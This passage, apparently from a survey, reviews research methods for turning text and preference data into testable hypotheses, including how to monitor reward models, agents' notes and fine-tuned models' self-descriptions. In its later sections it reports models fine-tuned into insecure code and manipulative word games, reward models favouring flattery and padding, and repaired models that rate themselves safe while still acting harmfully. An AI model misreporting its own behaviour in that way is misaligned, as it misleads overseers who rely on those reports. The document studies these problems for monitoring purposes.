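Upworthy decided at random who saw which headline, but an adaptive system deliberately sends different messages to different people. If the shop's analyst ran HypotheSAEs on its first 20,000 emails with purchases as the target, urgent lines would seem to reduce purchases by 6.4 per 1,000 emails, largely because lapsed customers received most of the urgent lines.

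A published case shows how convincing such a pattern can look. In US Congress speeches from 2005 to 2007, HypotheSAEs found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker, and the pattern held up on new speeches. But Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* that the phrase belongs mainly to whichever party has the majority, and about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The pattern disappeared when they took the session into account, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority.

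Testing on held-out data gave no protection, because the held-out speeches came from the same Congress. The shop has the same problem if it finds patterns in half of its emails and tests them on the other half, because the system chose who got which line in both halves.

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) offer two methods for changing the second step of HypotheSAEs so that the analyst can name the circumstances to hold fixed. These circumstances, called covariates, might be the type of customer or the month.

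The first, demeaning, subtracts each group's average from both the features and the outcomes, so that the regression compares texts only within the same group. It can also give extra weight to small groups so that larger ones don't dominate the results. The second adds interaction terms, which let a feature have a different effect in each group.

Among the shop's regular customers, urgent lines lead to 2 fewer purchases per 1,000 emails than plain ones, and among lapsed customers they lead to 2 more. Demeaning by customer type removes the misleading figure of −6.4, but it averages these two effects to zero. Although that average is correct, it would lead the analyst to discard the pattern that the system acts on. Interaction terms would recover both effects.

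Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off in sets of congressional bills where they had planted known differences. When the relevant topics were rarest, demeaning with extra weight scored 0.53 out of 1 for recovering the planted differences, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary lasso and 0.21 for interaction terms. When the differences reversed between two periods, only interaction terms recovered them. An analyst who doesn't know which case applies should probably run both demeaning with extra weight and interaction terms.

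On real congressional speeches and transcripts of maths lessons, experts judged the patterns from the new methods more useful than those that only the ordinary lasso had found. This result may not hold for headlines or emails. The analyst also has to think of the right covariate and have it in the log. For example, a shop can't control for a sale if it didn't record which emails went out during the sale.

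### Agents that propose and test

Sengupta and colleagues' system, ExperiGen, uses two language-model agents for part of this job. A generator proposes a hypothesis, and an experimenter decides how to measure it and what to hold fixed, writes and runs the statistical code, and returns the effect size and p-value. The generator then revises the hypothesis, for example by adding a condition or suggesting a possible confounder. In the congressional data, it found the same phrase as HypotheSAEs, identified the session as a possible confounder, requested a test that included it, and rejected the hypothesis. The significance threshold becomes stricter with each further round of revision, and the generator uses accepted hypotheses to guide its next proposals towards different ones.

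ExperiGen can also find patterns that no single text contains. On a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views, replies from the first people to respond succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later ones. An autoencoder that reads only the replies can't detect their order. For the shop, ExperiGen might find that the third urgent email in a week sells less than the first.

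Sengupta and colleagues report that their method produced two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods. They also tested one finding in a live experiment at a large consumer brand, randomly sending traffic to the old sign-up form or to one that was horizontally centred and had a soft shadow. The new design brought 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400. This is strong evidence that the design worked on those pages, but the position and the shadow changed together, so the result doesn't establish which change mattered.

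The evidence on headlines is weaker and conflicts with Movva and colleagues' results. The table shows how often each method picked the right headline in Sengupta and colleagues' test, with GPT-4o making the predictions.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| ExperiGen | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o without examples or hypotheses | 68.2% |
| HypoGeniC | 63.2% |
| HypotheSAEs | 61.9% |

HypotheSAEs, which beat HypoGeniC in the paper that introduced it, comes last here. The amount of data may explain the difference. An autoencoder needs many texts, and this version of the headline task has fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas Movva and colleagues trained on 8,800 pairs. On 40,000 examples of congressional speech, Sengupta and colleagues themselves found HypotheSAEs slightly ahead of HypoGeniC, at 73.9% to 72.6%. The two teams also used different language models to propose hypotheses, and each found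 its own method best.

GPT-4o did nearly as well as these methods with no hypotheses. With at most 1,000 test headlines, an accuracy of 68.2% has a standard error of at least 1.5 points, so ExperiGen's lead of 1.8 points could be chance. A monitor still needs readable patterns, which predictions alone don't provide. But a model that can already predict which headlines people click on may propose patterns it learned elsewhere, so the shop should check that its own data support them.

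### Unstable features and simpler tools

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features if their random starting values differ, which matters for recurring reports. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied this using artificial data whose true features were known. For the TopK type that HypotheSAEs uses, the learned features matched the true ones almost perfectly with 3,072 features (a similarity of 0.98 out of 1) but hardly at all with 12,288 (0.18). Recovery also got worse when some features were much rarer than others, as ideas in real text are.

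Their alternative, ConSDL, works out the best combination of features for each text separately, whereas an ordinary autoencoder estimates it in a single pass. Its features were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six existing types. Choi and colleagues tested it on the internal activations of vision and language models, so we don't yet know whether it produces better hypotheses about clicks.

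If the shop retrained its autoencoder every week, a feature could vanish from the report although the system hadn't changed. To avoid this, the analyst can use the autoencoder to find a pattern and then count the pattern without it. Once "names a deadline" is on the list, the analyst can have the same language model check every email from all eight weeks for one. Its mistakes will then at least be similar each week. If it catches 90% of the lines that name a deadline and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a true rise from 20% to 50% will appear as 22% to 47.5%. The analyst can occasionally train new autoencoders to look for more patterns, and should have more confidence in those that turn up in several runs.

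Critics also argue that simpler tools do the same job better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Those that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's own numbers. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts, and found that simple ones, including just asking a language model, beat the autoencoder. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

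Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount these results and reply that they concern known concepts. Somebody had already decided to look for basketball players, and the autoencoder could only be a worse detector because it loses some information when it compresses a text. An autoencoder can still supply a list of candidate patterns when nobody knows what to look for and a classifier therefore has no target. Its errors also matter less in this role, because the analyst can check each named pattern directly against the data and drop the ones that fail.

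The reply comes from the same five researchers who created HypotheSAEs, but the distinction is sound. Checking the names removes false patterns but can't recover patterns that the autoencoder missed, which seem to matter for headlines. Predictions from all 288 features had an AUC 0.08 lower than predictions from the original embeddings, so the headlines contain useful information that HypotheSAEs could not have named. Larger autoencoders didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines. The distinction also doesn't explain why ExperiGen, which also looks for unknown patterns but uses no autoencoder, found more of them.

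The choice of tool depends on whether the operator already suspects a particular problem. A shop that worries about false product claims, like the silicone watch case in El and Zou's experiment, should have a language model check every message for them. An autoencoder is more useful for finding patterns nobody at the shop has thought of, and it can list candidates for about a dollar.

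## Putting a model's learned preferences into words

Companies that tune a language model on people's choices often have a second network, and studying it can reveal more about the language model's habits than reading the model's messages can. This second network, called a preference model or reward model, is trained on pairs of responses, each labeled with the one people chose, and it can then score any new response. The company trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. The operator has to find out what the preference model rewards because it learned this from data, whereas in the shop somebody decided that the reward would be a purchase within 24 hours.

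An operator can submit any two texts to the preference model and see which scores higher, but not why. A description of the preference model also covers only what training pushes the chatbot towards, which may differ from what the chatbot has learned so far.

### Why choices leave the reasons open

Most preference models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a utility u, and the probability that someone chooses a over b is

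P(a over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two options with equal utility each win half the time. An option whose utility is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose utility is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The model computes a new text's utility from its features. In the simplest case, utility is a weighted sum of these features, so only the features on which the two options differ affect the prediction.

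Suppose the shop shows customers an urgent subject line and a plain one, and 73% say they would rather open the urgent one. Every urgent line also names a deadline. The weights on urgency and on deadlines must then add up to 1, but any pair with that sum fits the responses equally well.

| Weight on urgency | Weight on deadlines | Urgent line with a deadline beats plain | Urgent line without a deadline beats plain |
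|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 95% |

As with the conversion rate, more data of the same kind would not separate the two weights. Modellers usually add a penalty on large weights, which here would set each to 0.5, even though no customer has provided evidence for an even split.

In real models, the observed choices leave far more of the weights undetermined. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) represents each option as an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices constrain the weights in at most 20 directions, so the weights could change in at least 4,076 other directions without affecting the model's predictions for those choices. When a student picks Brown University over Penn State, people assume that small classes mattered and alphabetical order didn't, but a standard preference model has no such assumption built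 in.

### From Weights to Words

The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues supplies that assumption. It collects plausible reasons from a language model and lets the preference model use only those. It has five stages:

1. *Sample pairs.* The researchers drew 100 pairs of options from a collection, such as a set of films, and mixed similar pairs with very different ones.
2. *Collect reasons.* A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote five reasons for choosing each option in a pair, about 1,000 reasons in all.
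3. *Condense the reasons.* The same model grouped them into themes and turned the main themes into named dimensions, with a description of each dimension's low and high ends. For films, "emotional depth" runs from *Meet the Spartans* to *The Color Purple*.
4. *Score the options.* For each dimension, the language model compared pairs of options and judged which had more of the quality. A Bradley–Terry model turned about 30 such judgments per option into a score.
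5. *Find the direction.* A regression found the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best predicted the scores on each dimension.

These stages use no human choices, so the names reflect what a language model predicts people will care about. In the experiments, the preference model then measured how far two options differed along ten named directions and used human choices to fit only ten weights per person.

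People can also correct the model as it learns. After each choice, a web page showed participants three sentences about the dimensions on which the two options differed most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". Some participants kept or removed each sentence, while others moved it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

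The researchers averaged these answers for each dimension to get a second set of weights, θ̄, and scaled it to the size of the weights learned from choices alone. The final weights θ minimize

−Σₜ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here uₜ lists the differences between the options in choice t, and yₜ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The first term makes the weights fit the choices, the second keeps them small, and the third pulls them towards the person's edits.

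In the shop's example, suppose a customer removes the sentence about urgency and keeps the one about deadlines, so that θ̄ is 0 for urgency and 1 for deadlines. Suppose also that the choices still force the two weights to add up to 1 but don't determine how that total is split, so the missing information has to come from the edit. With μ at 0, the edit has no effect and each weight is 0.5. With μ equal to λ, the weights are 0.25 for urgency and 0.75 for deadlines, and with μ a hundred times larger than λ, they are almost exactly 0 and 1.

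### Two experiments with 899 people

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly fitted the model to 19 of a person's choices and predicted the remaining one. The table gives the gains in percentage points, and the gains from edits are in addition to those from the named directions.

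| Change to the preference model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named directions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Edits by keeping or removing sentences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Edits on a five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Ten random directions are an easy baseline to beat, since they predicted only 52% to 57% of choices in the researchers' simulations with artificial participants. A harder baseline is the ten unnamed directions that capture the most variation between options. The named directions predicted choices better than these on dilemmas and about as well on films, so the readable summary was no less accurate than a good unreadable one of the same size.

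The evidence for edits is weaker. The gains in the table come from settings of μ and λ that the researchers chose after the experiment, using data from other participants. With the settings used during the experiment, edits added 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8 was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people to set μ for a new topic. Edits also help less as participants make more choices.

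In all four comparisons, participants preferred the profiles that included their edits, even in the film version, where the edits did not improve accuracy. They may have liked those profiles because they had just helped write them. An operator therefore won't learn whether a description of users' preferences predicts their choices by asking them whether it looks right.

The named dimensions also leave out most of the differences between options. They cover 14.6% to 17.2% of the variance for dilemmas, films and wines, and only 6.2% for language-model responses. For those responses, the best 15 unnamed directions would cover about 43%.

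Low coverage is not a failure in itself, because options differ in many ways that nobody cares about. The list of 15 dimensions for language-model responses is more worrying because it omits truthfulness and flattery, though it includes conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and sustainability. A preference model restricted to this list could not have shown that users were rewarding flattery, as they may have done before OpenAI's GPT‑4o update. The effect would have appeared under a related dimension, perhaps emotional resonance.

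The method also builds its own preference model on general-purpose embeddings, rather than putting into words the preferences learned by the large network a company already uses to train its chatbot. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the use of a language model's internal activations to future work.

### What the choice data reward

A company can also examine people's choices before it trains anything on them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to pairs of responses. Its autoencoder describes the difference between the two responses' embeddings with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. The final regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with the difference in length held fixed.

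People can only show a preference about something that varies between the responses they compare, so how a company generates those responses limits what it can learn. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model, prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and differed in content, such as whether they discussed the environment. The choices in each dataset therefore reveal little about the preferences recorded in the other.

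Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. In the data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. In the strongest examples, the response correctly refused a toxic request, and the competing response often contained unsafe content. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that asks a language model to compress preference data into written principles, missed this pattern.

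In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people disliked the passages about sustainability because they were irrelevant to the question, so the result probably doesn't mean that annotators don't care about the environment. A preference model trained on the data could still learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

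In the same dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

These effects are correlations, but Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a pattern whether or not it caused people's choices. They tested whether the refusal pattern in the LMArena data affected a model trained on it. A preference model trained on that data identified the safe response in only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. It scored 46.2% on safety, with no significant loss elsewhere, so the description of the data had correctly predicted an effect on the trained model.

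### Rewriting responses to test an explanation

An operator with a trained preference model can test an explanation of its scores by editing a response and scoring it again. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to explain why a preference model scored one response above another. The explainer reads the prompt and both responses and lists mechanisms, meaning concrete writing habits that are stronger in the higher-scoring response.

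An editing model then makes two rewrites for each mechanism. It adds the habit to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. To test assertive wording, one of the mechanisms, the editing model might change "can expect" to "should expect" in a forecast and leave the rest of the answer alone.

The results are also used to train the explainer. The explainer first learns to imitate sample explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several mechanisms for each pair, and a second round of training favours those that passed both rewrites over those that didn't. The table gives the share of mechanisms that passed both rewrites on 300 new pairs, using an explainer with 4 billion parameters. Contrastive Explanations is an earlier method that picks from a fixed list of attributes.

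| Preference model | Contrastive Explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

If the two scores rose or fell at random, independently of each other, a quarter of the mechanisms would pass. RewardExplainer does clearly better than that and better than GPT-4o, but more than half of its mechanisms still fail. An operator should therefore run the rewrites on every explanation that goes into a report, even after training the explainer.

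The explanations do much better at predicting which response the preference model favoured. They are correct 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 75% to 79% for GPT-4o's explanations. A habit can accompany high scores without causing them, so it may predict the winner even if adding or removing it doesn't change the score.

It is hard to change only one thing in a rewrite. Adding a deadline to one of the shop's subject lines also makes it longer, and the score may rise because of the length. He et al. instruct the editing model to preserve everything else as closely as possible, but a language model may not always succeed.

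From 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, researchers identified six habits that can raise a score without improving the answer, including padding, polished language, restating what the user said and adding precise uncertainty ranges. They inserted such habits into responses that people had rejected and trained the preference model to keep ranking those responses lower. Its score on a benchmark of such habits rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the habits accounts for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. For the other two preference models, the extra gains were 3.1 and 0.4 points.

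### Reward models built from named concepts

A company can instead build a preference model that scores a response on named qualities and uses the weighted sum as the reward. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten qualities, including correctness, honesty, verbosity and readability. One network estimates how much of each quality a response has, and another sets the weights according to the prompt.

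Suppose correctness has a weight of 2 and readability a weight of 1. One response scores 0.1 lower on correctness and 0.5 higher on readability than another, and the two are equal on everything else. Its total score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 higher, so the model gives it a 57% chance of being preferred. An operator can see that better readability outweighed lower correctness and decide whether that is acceptable.

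Laguna and colleagues mainly studied how to choose which labels to collect for these qualities. Picking the most informative labels improved estimates of the qualities faster than picking at random, while accuracy in predicting preferences stayed about the same. They did not compare the model with an opaque one, so their results don't show whether a readable model performs worse.

Three other projects offer a comparison. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a language model score responses against a written rubric and then fits a weight to each criterion. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025) derives written criteria from only 70 pairs and gives them to a language model to apply, without training the model's weights. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add four named signals to an ordinary text network.

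| Project | Readable part | Result | Opaque comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* | Written criteria | 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models | 78.2% for a trained reward model also based on Qwen3-8B |
| Oprea and Bâra | Length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt | AUC of up to 0.84 | AUC below 0.74 for the text network alone |
| *From Constitutions to Control* | Weighted rubric scores | Close agreement with opaque reward models for two of three language models | The opaque models' agreement with one another |

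Part of each model remains opaque, even though these results suggest that readability doesn't reduce performance and may even improve it. With written criteria, an operator can read what the language model is supposed to check but can't see how it reaches a verdict. Oprea and Bâra's text network still contributes to every score, and the four signals may have helped simply by adding information. In Laguna and colleagues' model, a quality such as honesty means whatever GPT-4o labelled as honest.

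Movva and colleagues' results show more clearly how much accuracy is lost by dropping the opaque part. A regression on their readable autoencoder features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, while an ordinary reward model reached 0.766. Since guessing gives 0.5, the regression achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. A company might reasonably train its chatbot on the more accurate model and use the readable one only for monitoring, but then the report would describe a different model from the one used in training.

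### Comparing two snapshots

A company that retrains its models every week also needs to report what changed. If it keeps a snapshot of each version, it can give the August and September preference models the same few thousand pairs of responses and look for pairs that they rank differently. Because the pairs are the same, a change in users' questions can't explain the differences. The company can then propose an explanation, such as a new preference for assertive wording, and test it by rewriting responses to be more assertive and scoring them with both snapshots. If the assertive wording raises the September score but not the August one, the preference model has started to reward it.

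With access to the weights, the company can also track directions inside the network that correspond to named concepts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a measurement of this kind for six concepts, including agreement and hedging. It derives each concept's direction in the model's activations from contrasting pairs of texts, then adds multiples of that direction to the activations and records how the model's score changes.

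In a Skywork reward model, adding one unit of the agreement direction raised the score by about 1.0, and adding one unit of the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. The score changed almost perfectly linearly over the range tested. In ArmoRM, another reward model, one unit of hedging raised the score by only 0.006. The two models may score in different units, but they also differ on a measure that has no units, the cosine between a concept's direction and the direction that determines the score. This cosine reached 0.34 in Skywork and at most 0.08 in ArmoRM.

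These figures compare two separate models. Taking the same measurements on two snapshots of one model could show whether agreement had gained influence. But on a model like ArmoRM, the measurements might barely change even when the model's preferences had, because no single named direction has much effect on the score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, describes autoencoders trained on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter preference model. They can reveal which features most raise or lower its reward, without starting from a list of concepts.

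Researchers use the same idea on chatbots themselves. A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. To calculate it, they average the activations for responses that show the trait and subtract the average for responses that don't. If v is this direction and h̄ is a snapshot's average activation on a fixed set of prompts, the movement between two snapshots is

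(h̄_new − h̄_old)·v / ‖v‖.

Suppose the shop fine-tunes a language model every month to write its subject lines, and tracks a direction for pushiness. On 200 fixed prompts, the model's average position along this direction rises from 0.8 in August to 1.4 in September. To see how much the average varies by chance, the shop trains the September model twice more with different random seeds. If the averages of these copies differ by about 0.1, the rise of 0.6 is probably a real change, but if they differ by 0.5, it could easily be noise.

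The shop should then read the subject lines to check whether they became pushier. Fine-tuning can also change what a direction represents. An analyst can check for this by deriving the direction again from the new snapshot and comparing the two.

A tracker covers only the traits on its list. To find other changes, the shop can have both snapshots write lines for the same prompts. It can then run the procedure in *What's In My Human Feedback?* on the pairs, using it to predict which snapshot wrote each line.

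Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same dataset with different random seeds to check how much the features depend on the seed. A feature in one generally had a close counterpart in the other. This is more encouraging than the instability Choi and colleagues found in much larger autoencoders, perhaps because 32 features allow fewer arbitrary divisions.

Even a well-described change may have an unexpected cause. On questions that test whether off-topic material skews a preference model's scores, RM-Mistral-7B scored 47.4 before He and colleagues trained it on their targeted examples and 74.3 afterwards, a gain of 27 points. The version trained on ordinary preference data, without any targeted examples, scored 69.5, a gain of 22 points. Comparing only the snapshots from before and after the targeted training would therefore give the examples too much credit. A company that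 wants to know why its model changed should save intermediate snapshots and record what went into each round of training.

### Access and cost

The methods differ most in what the operator must be able to see. The table gives the main source of cost where researchers have not published a price.

| Method | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *From Weights to Words* | The options and people's choices | About 4 hours on four A100 graphics processors per subject, plus a pilot |
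| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Pairs of responses and people's choices | Up to 48,000 short judgments by a language model to check candidate names for one dataset |
| *RewardExplainer* | The preference model's score for any text, and its weights to correct it | Training a small explainer, then two rewrites and two new scores per mechanism |
| Concept-based reward models | Control over how the preference model is built | Labels or rubric scores for each named quality |
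| Named directions and persona vectors | The weights of both snapshots | Contrasting examples for each trait, then one run of the fixed prompts per snapshot |

The 48,000 judgments come from testing five candidate names for each of 32 features, with 300 test pairs per name. A company could reduce the number of judgments by testing fewer names.

A shop that rents its system from a vendor usually gets neither the scores nor the weights. It can still analyse its own customers' choices, and it can compare two versions' messages if it saved them or if the vendor keeps the old version running. It would have to persuade the vendor to run any tests that depend on the preference model, or at least to score a set of rewritten messages that the shop supplies.

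## Asking the system what it has learned

A shop whose vendor won't share scores or weights can still ask a language model what has been working. The answer is in plain English, but its value depends on its source. Suppose a hypothesis report contains the sentence "lapsed customers buy more when the subject line names a deadline". The sentence may come from the notes of an agent that writes the shop's emails and reads those notes before writing the next one. It may be the reply of a model that the shop fine-tuned on its sales and then asked about its habits. Or it may be a suggestion from a general chatbot that had no part in the campaign and was only shown the results.

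The agent's notes, the fine-tuned model's answer and the chatbot's explanation are easy to confuse because their wording can be identical. The agent's notes are part of the input to its next choice. The fine-tuned model answers using the same weights that write its emails, but what it says about itself isn't guaranteed to be true. The chatbot's only link to the system is the results in its prompt. The shop's original system is a contextual bandit, which keeps no notes and can't answer questions, so only the chatbot's explanation is available for it.

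### Notes the agent acts on

Agents that learn by writing notes give the most direct report, because the operator can read exactly what the agent reads. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has one language model play three roles. As generator, it attempts a task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it. As reflector, it draws lessons from what went right and wrong in the attempt. As curator, it turns those lessons into short entries. Ordinary code adds the entries to the notes and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how many times it was marked helpful and harmful.

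Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email and file storage. An agent built on the DeepSeek-V3.1 model averaged 42.4 without notes and 57.2 with notes from earlier tasks. It learned from signals such as whether its code ran, without access to correct answers. Everything the agent had learned was in the notes, so anyone who found a false or outdated note could delete it.

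Separate entries are also easier to monitor than a single running summary. In an older method, the language model rewrites all its notes after every task. Zhang and colleagues saw one such set of notes shrink from 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) to 122 in one step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. An operator comparing the two versions couldn't have told which lessons the agent had rejected and which it had lost. With numbered entries, the operator can compare two dates using a list of additions, edits and deletions, much like the changelog in a Reward Report.

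*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor that makes this comparison harder, because the procedure for writing the notes evolves along with the notes. An operator has to save both, since a new procedure can change the notes even when the evidence hasn't changed. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The longest would be the length of a short novel, so a weekly report could only summarize them, and a summary can lose lessons as the older method did.

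### Wrong, stale and unused notes

The quality of a note depends on the feedback behind it. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on two financial tasks without giving it the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on calculations but fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on labelling terms in company filings. They warn that when feedback is unreliable, misleading signals can pollute the notes.

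Purchases at the shop are also rare, so the reflector will often have only one successful email to learn from, and it will probably single out something in it as effective. The resulting note might accurately describe the agent's next emails but be wrong about the customers.

Notes also go out of date, and running totals can hide this. Suppose the note about deadlines receives 40 helpful marks and 2 harmful ones during a September sale, then 10 harmful marks in a row after it ends. Its totals of 40 and 12 still look good. If the shop dated each entry and counted the marks by month, the change would be obvious.

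Some notes have no effect on the agent, either because it ignores them or because the underlying model would have behaved the same way without them. The helpful marks can't reliably identify these notes, since they record the generator's own judgment of which notes it used. A better check is to delete the note and repeat the same tasks. Suppose the agent names a deadline in 60% of 200 emails to lapsed customers with the note and in 58% of 200 without it. The difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the note appears to have little effect and the habit probably has another source. If the share fell to 20% without the note, the agent would clearly be acting on it.

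If two notes give the same advice, deleting one may change nothing, as with the shop's two equivalent urgent lines. An analyst should therefore delete all the notes on a topic together.

### Models that describe their training

When feedback changes a model's weights, there is no list of what it learned for people to read, but the model may still be able to describe it. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had trained them to describe themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The ranges in the table cover results from two sizes of fine-tuning adjustment, one very small and one larger. For the word game, they also cover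 two secret words.

| What the model learned to do | What the researchers asked, for example | Answers that reflected the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer gambles to smaller certain gains | Whether it prefers risk or safety | 100% |
| Write code with security holes | Whether its code is secure or insecure | 82–85% |
| Lead a user to utter a secret word | Which word it wants the user to say | 56–72% |

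A model might do well on such questions just by admitting to any fault they mention. To test this, Bozoukov and colleagues extracted the change in a model's activations that came from learning one behaviour, applied it to a model, and asked about the other behaviour. Only 10% to 22% of the answers claimed it, so the answers were specific to what the model had learned.

A model pushed towards risky options may pick the word "risk" whenever a question offers it, so the perfect score for risk may reflect another instance of the behaviour rather than a description of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. The models could then report these weights accurately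 without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge. A hypothesis report needs this kind of information, because a weight shows how much an attribute matters as well as its direction.

In all these experiments, however, the researchers had chosen the behaviour and knew what to ask. Few operators would think to ask a model whether its code is insecure unless they already suspected it.

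In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and had the models rate themselves on traits such as good or evil. The two measures ranked the 15 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

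Some models' self-ratings became misleading after the repair. In the models trained on trivia, average measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The scales aren't equivalent, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt, but the self-ratings clearly improved much more than the measured behaviour. The full-sized model recovered most of its good behaviour. The two smaller ones rated themselves as largely safe again while still giving harmful responses, so an operator who trusted their answers would have ended the repair too early.

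### Ordinary models describe AI in general

Models not fine-tuned in this way seem to be poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to users. In one evaluation, they measured for each academic subject how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, then asked the model to predict these rates. The table shows how well different predictions tracked a model's measured behaviour across situations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

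| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

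The models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. Special knowledge of themselves should have made them more accurate, so the result suggests that both sets of answers draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. The larger recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also showed no detectable advantage in describing themselves, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a small one.

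Asking a model about itself did make its answers more favourable. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objection on any subject. Blandfort and Pawar reasonably conclude that an answer of "I would not" shouldn't reassure anyone, and that asking about AI agents in general is at least as informative and less biased.

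These results conflict less with the fine-tuning experiments than they seem to. Fine-tuning had changed those models greatly in a single direction, which can show up in a crude self-rating. Blandfort and Pawar asked which situations bring out a behaviour more than others, and a hypothesis report needs that finer detail. A company could still, with little effort, ask every snapshot of its model the same questions, provided that training never rewards the answers. A large shift in the answers would be a reason to investigate, but unchanged answers would be weak evidence that the model had not changed.

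### Training a model to explain itself

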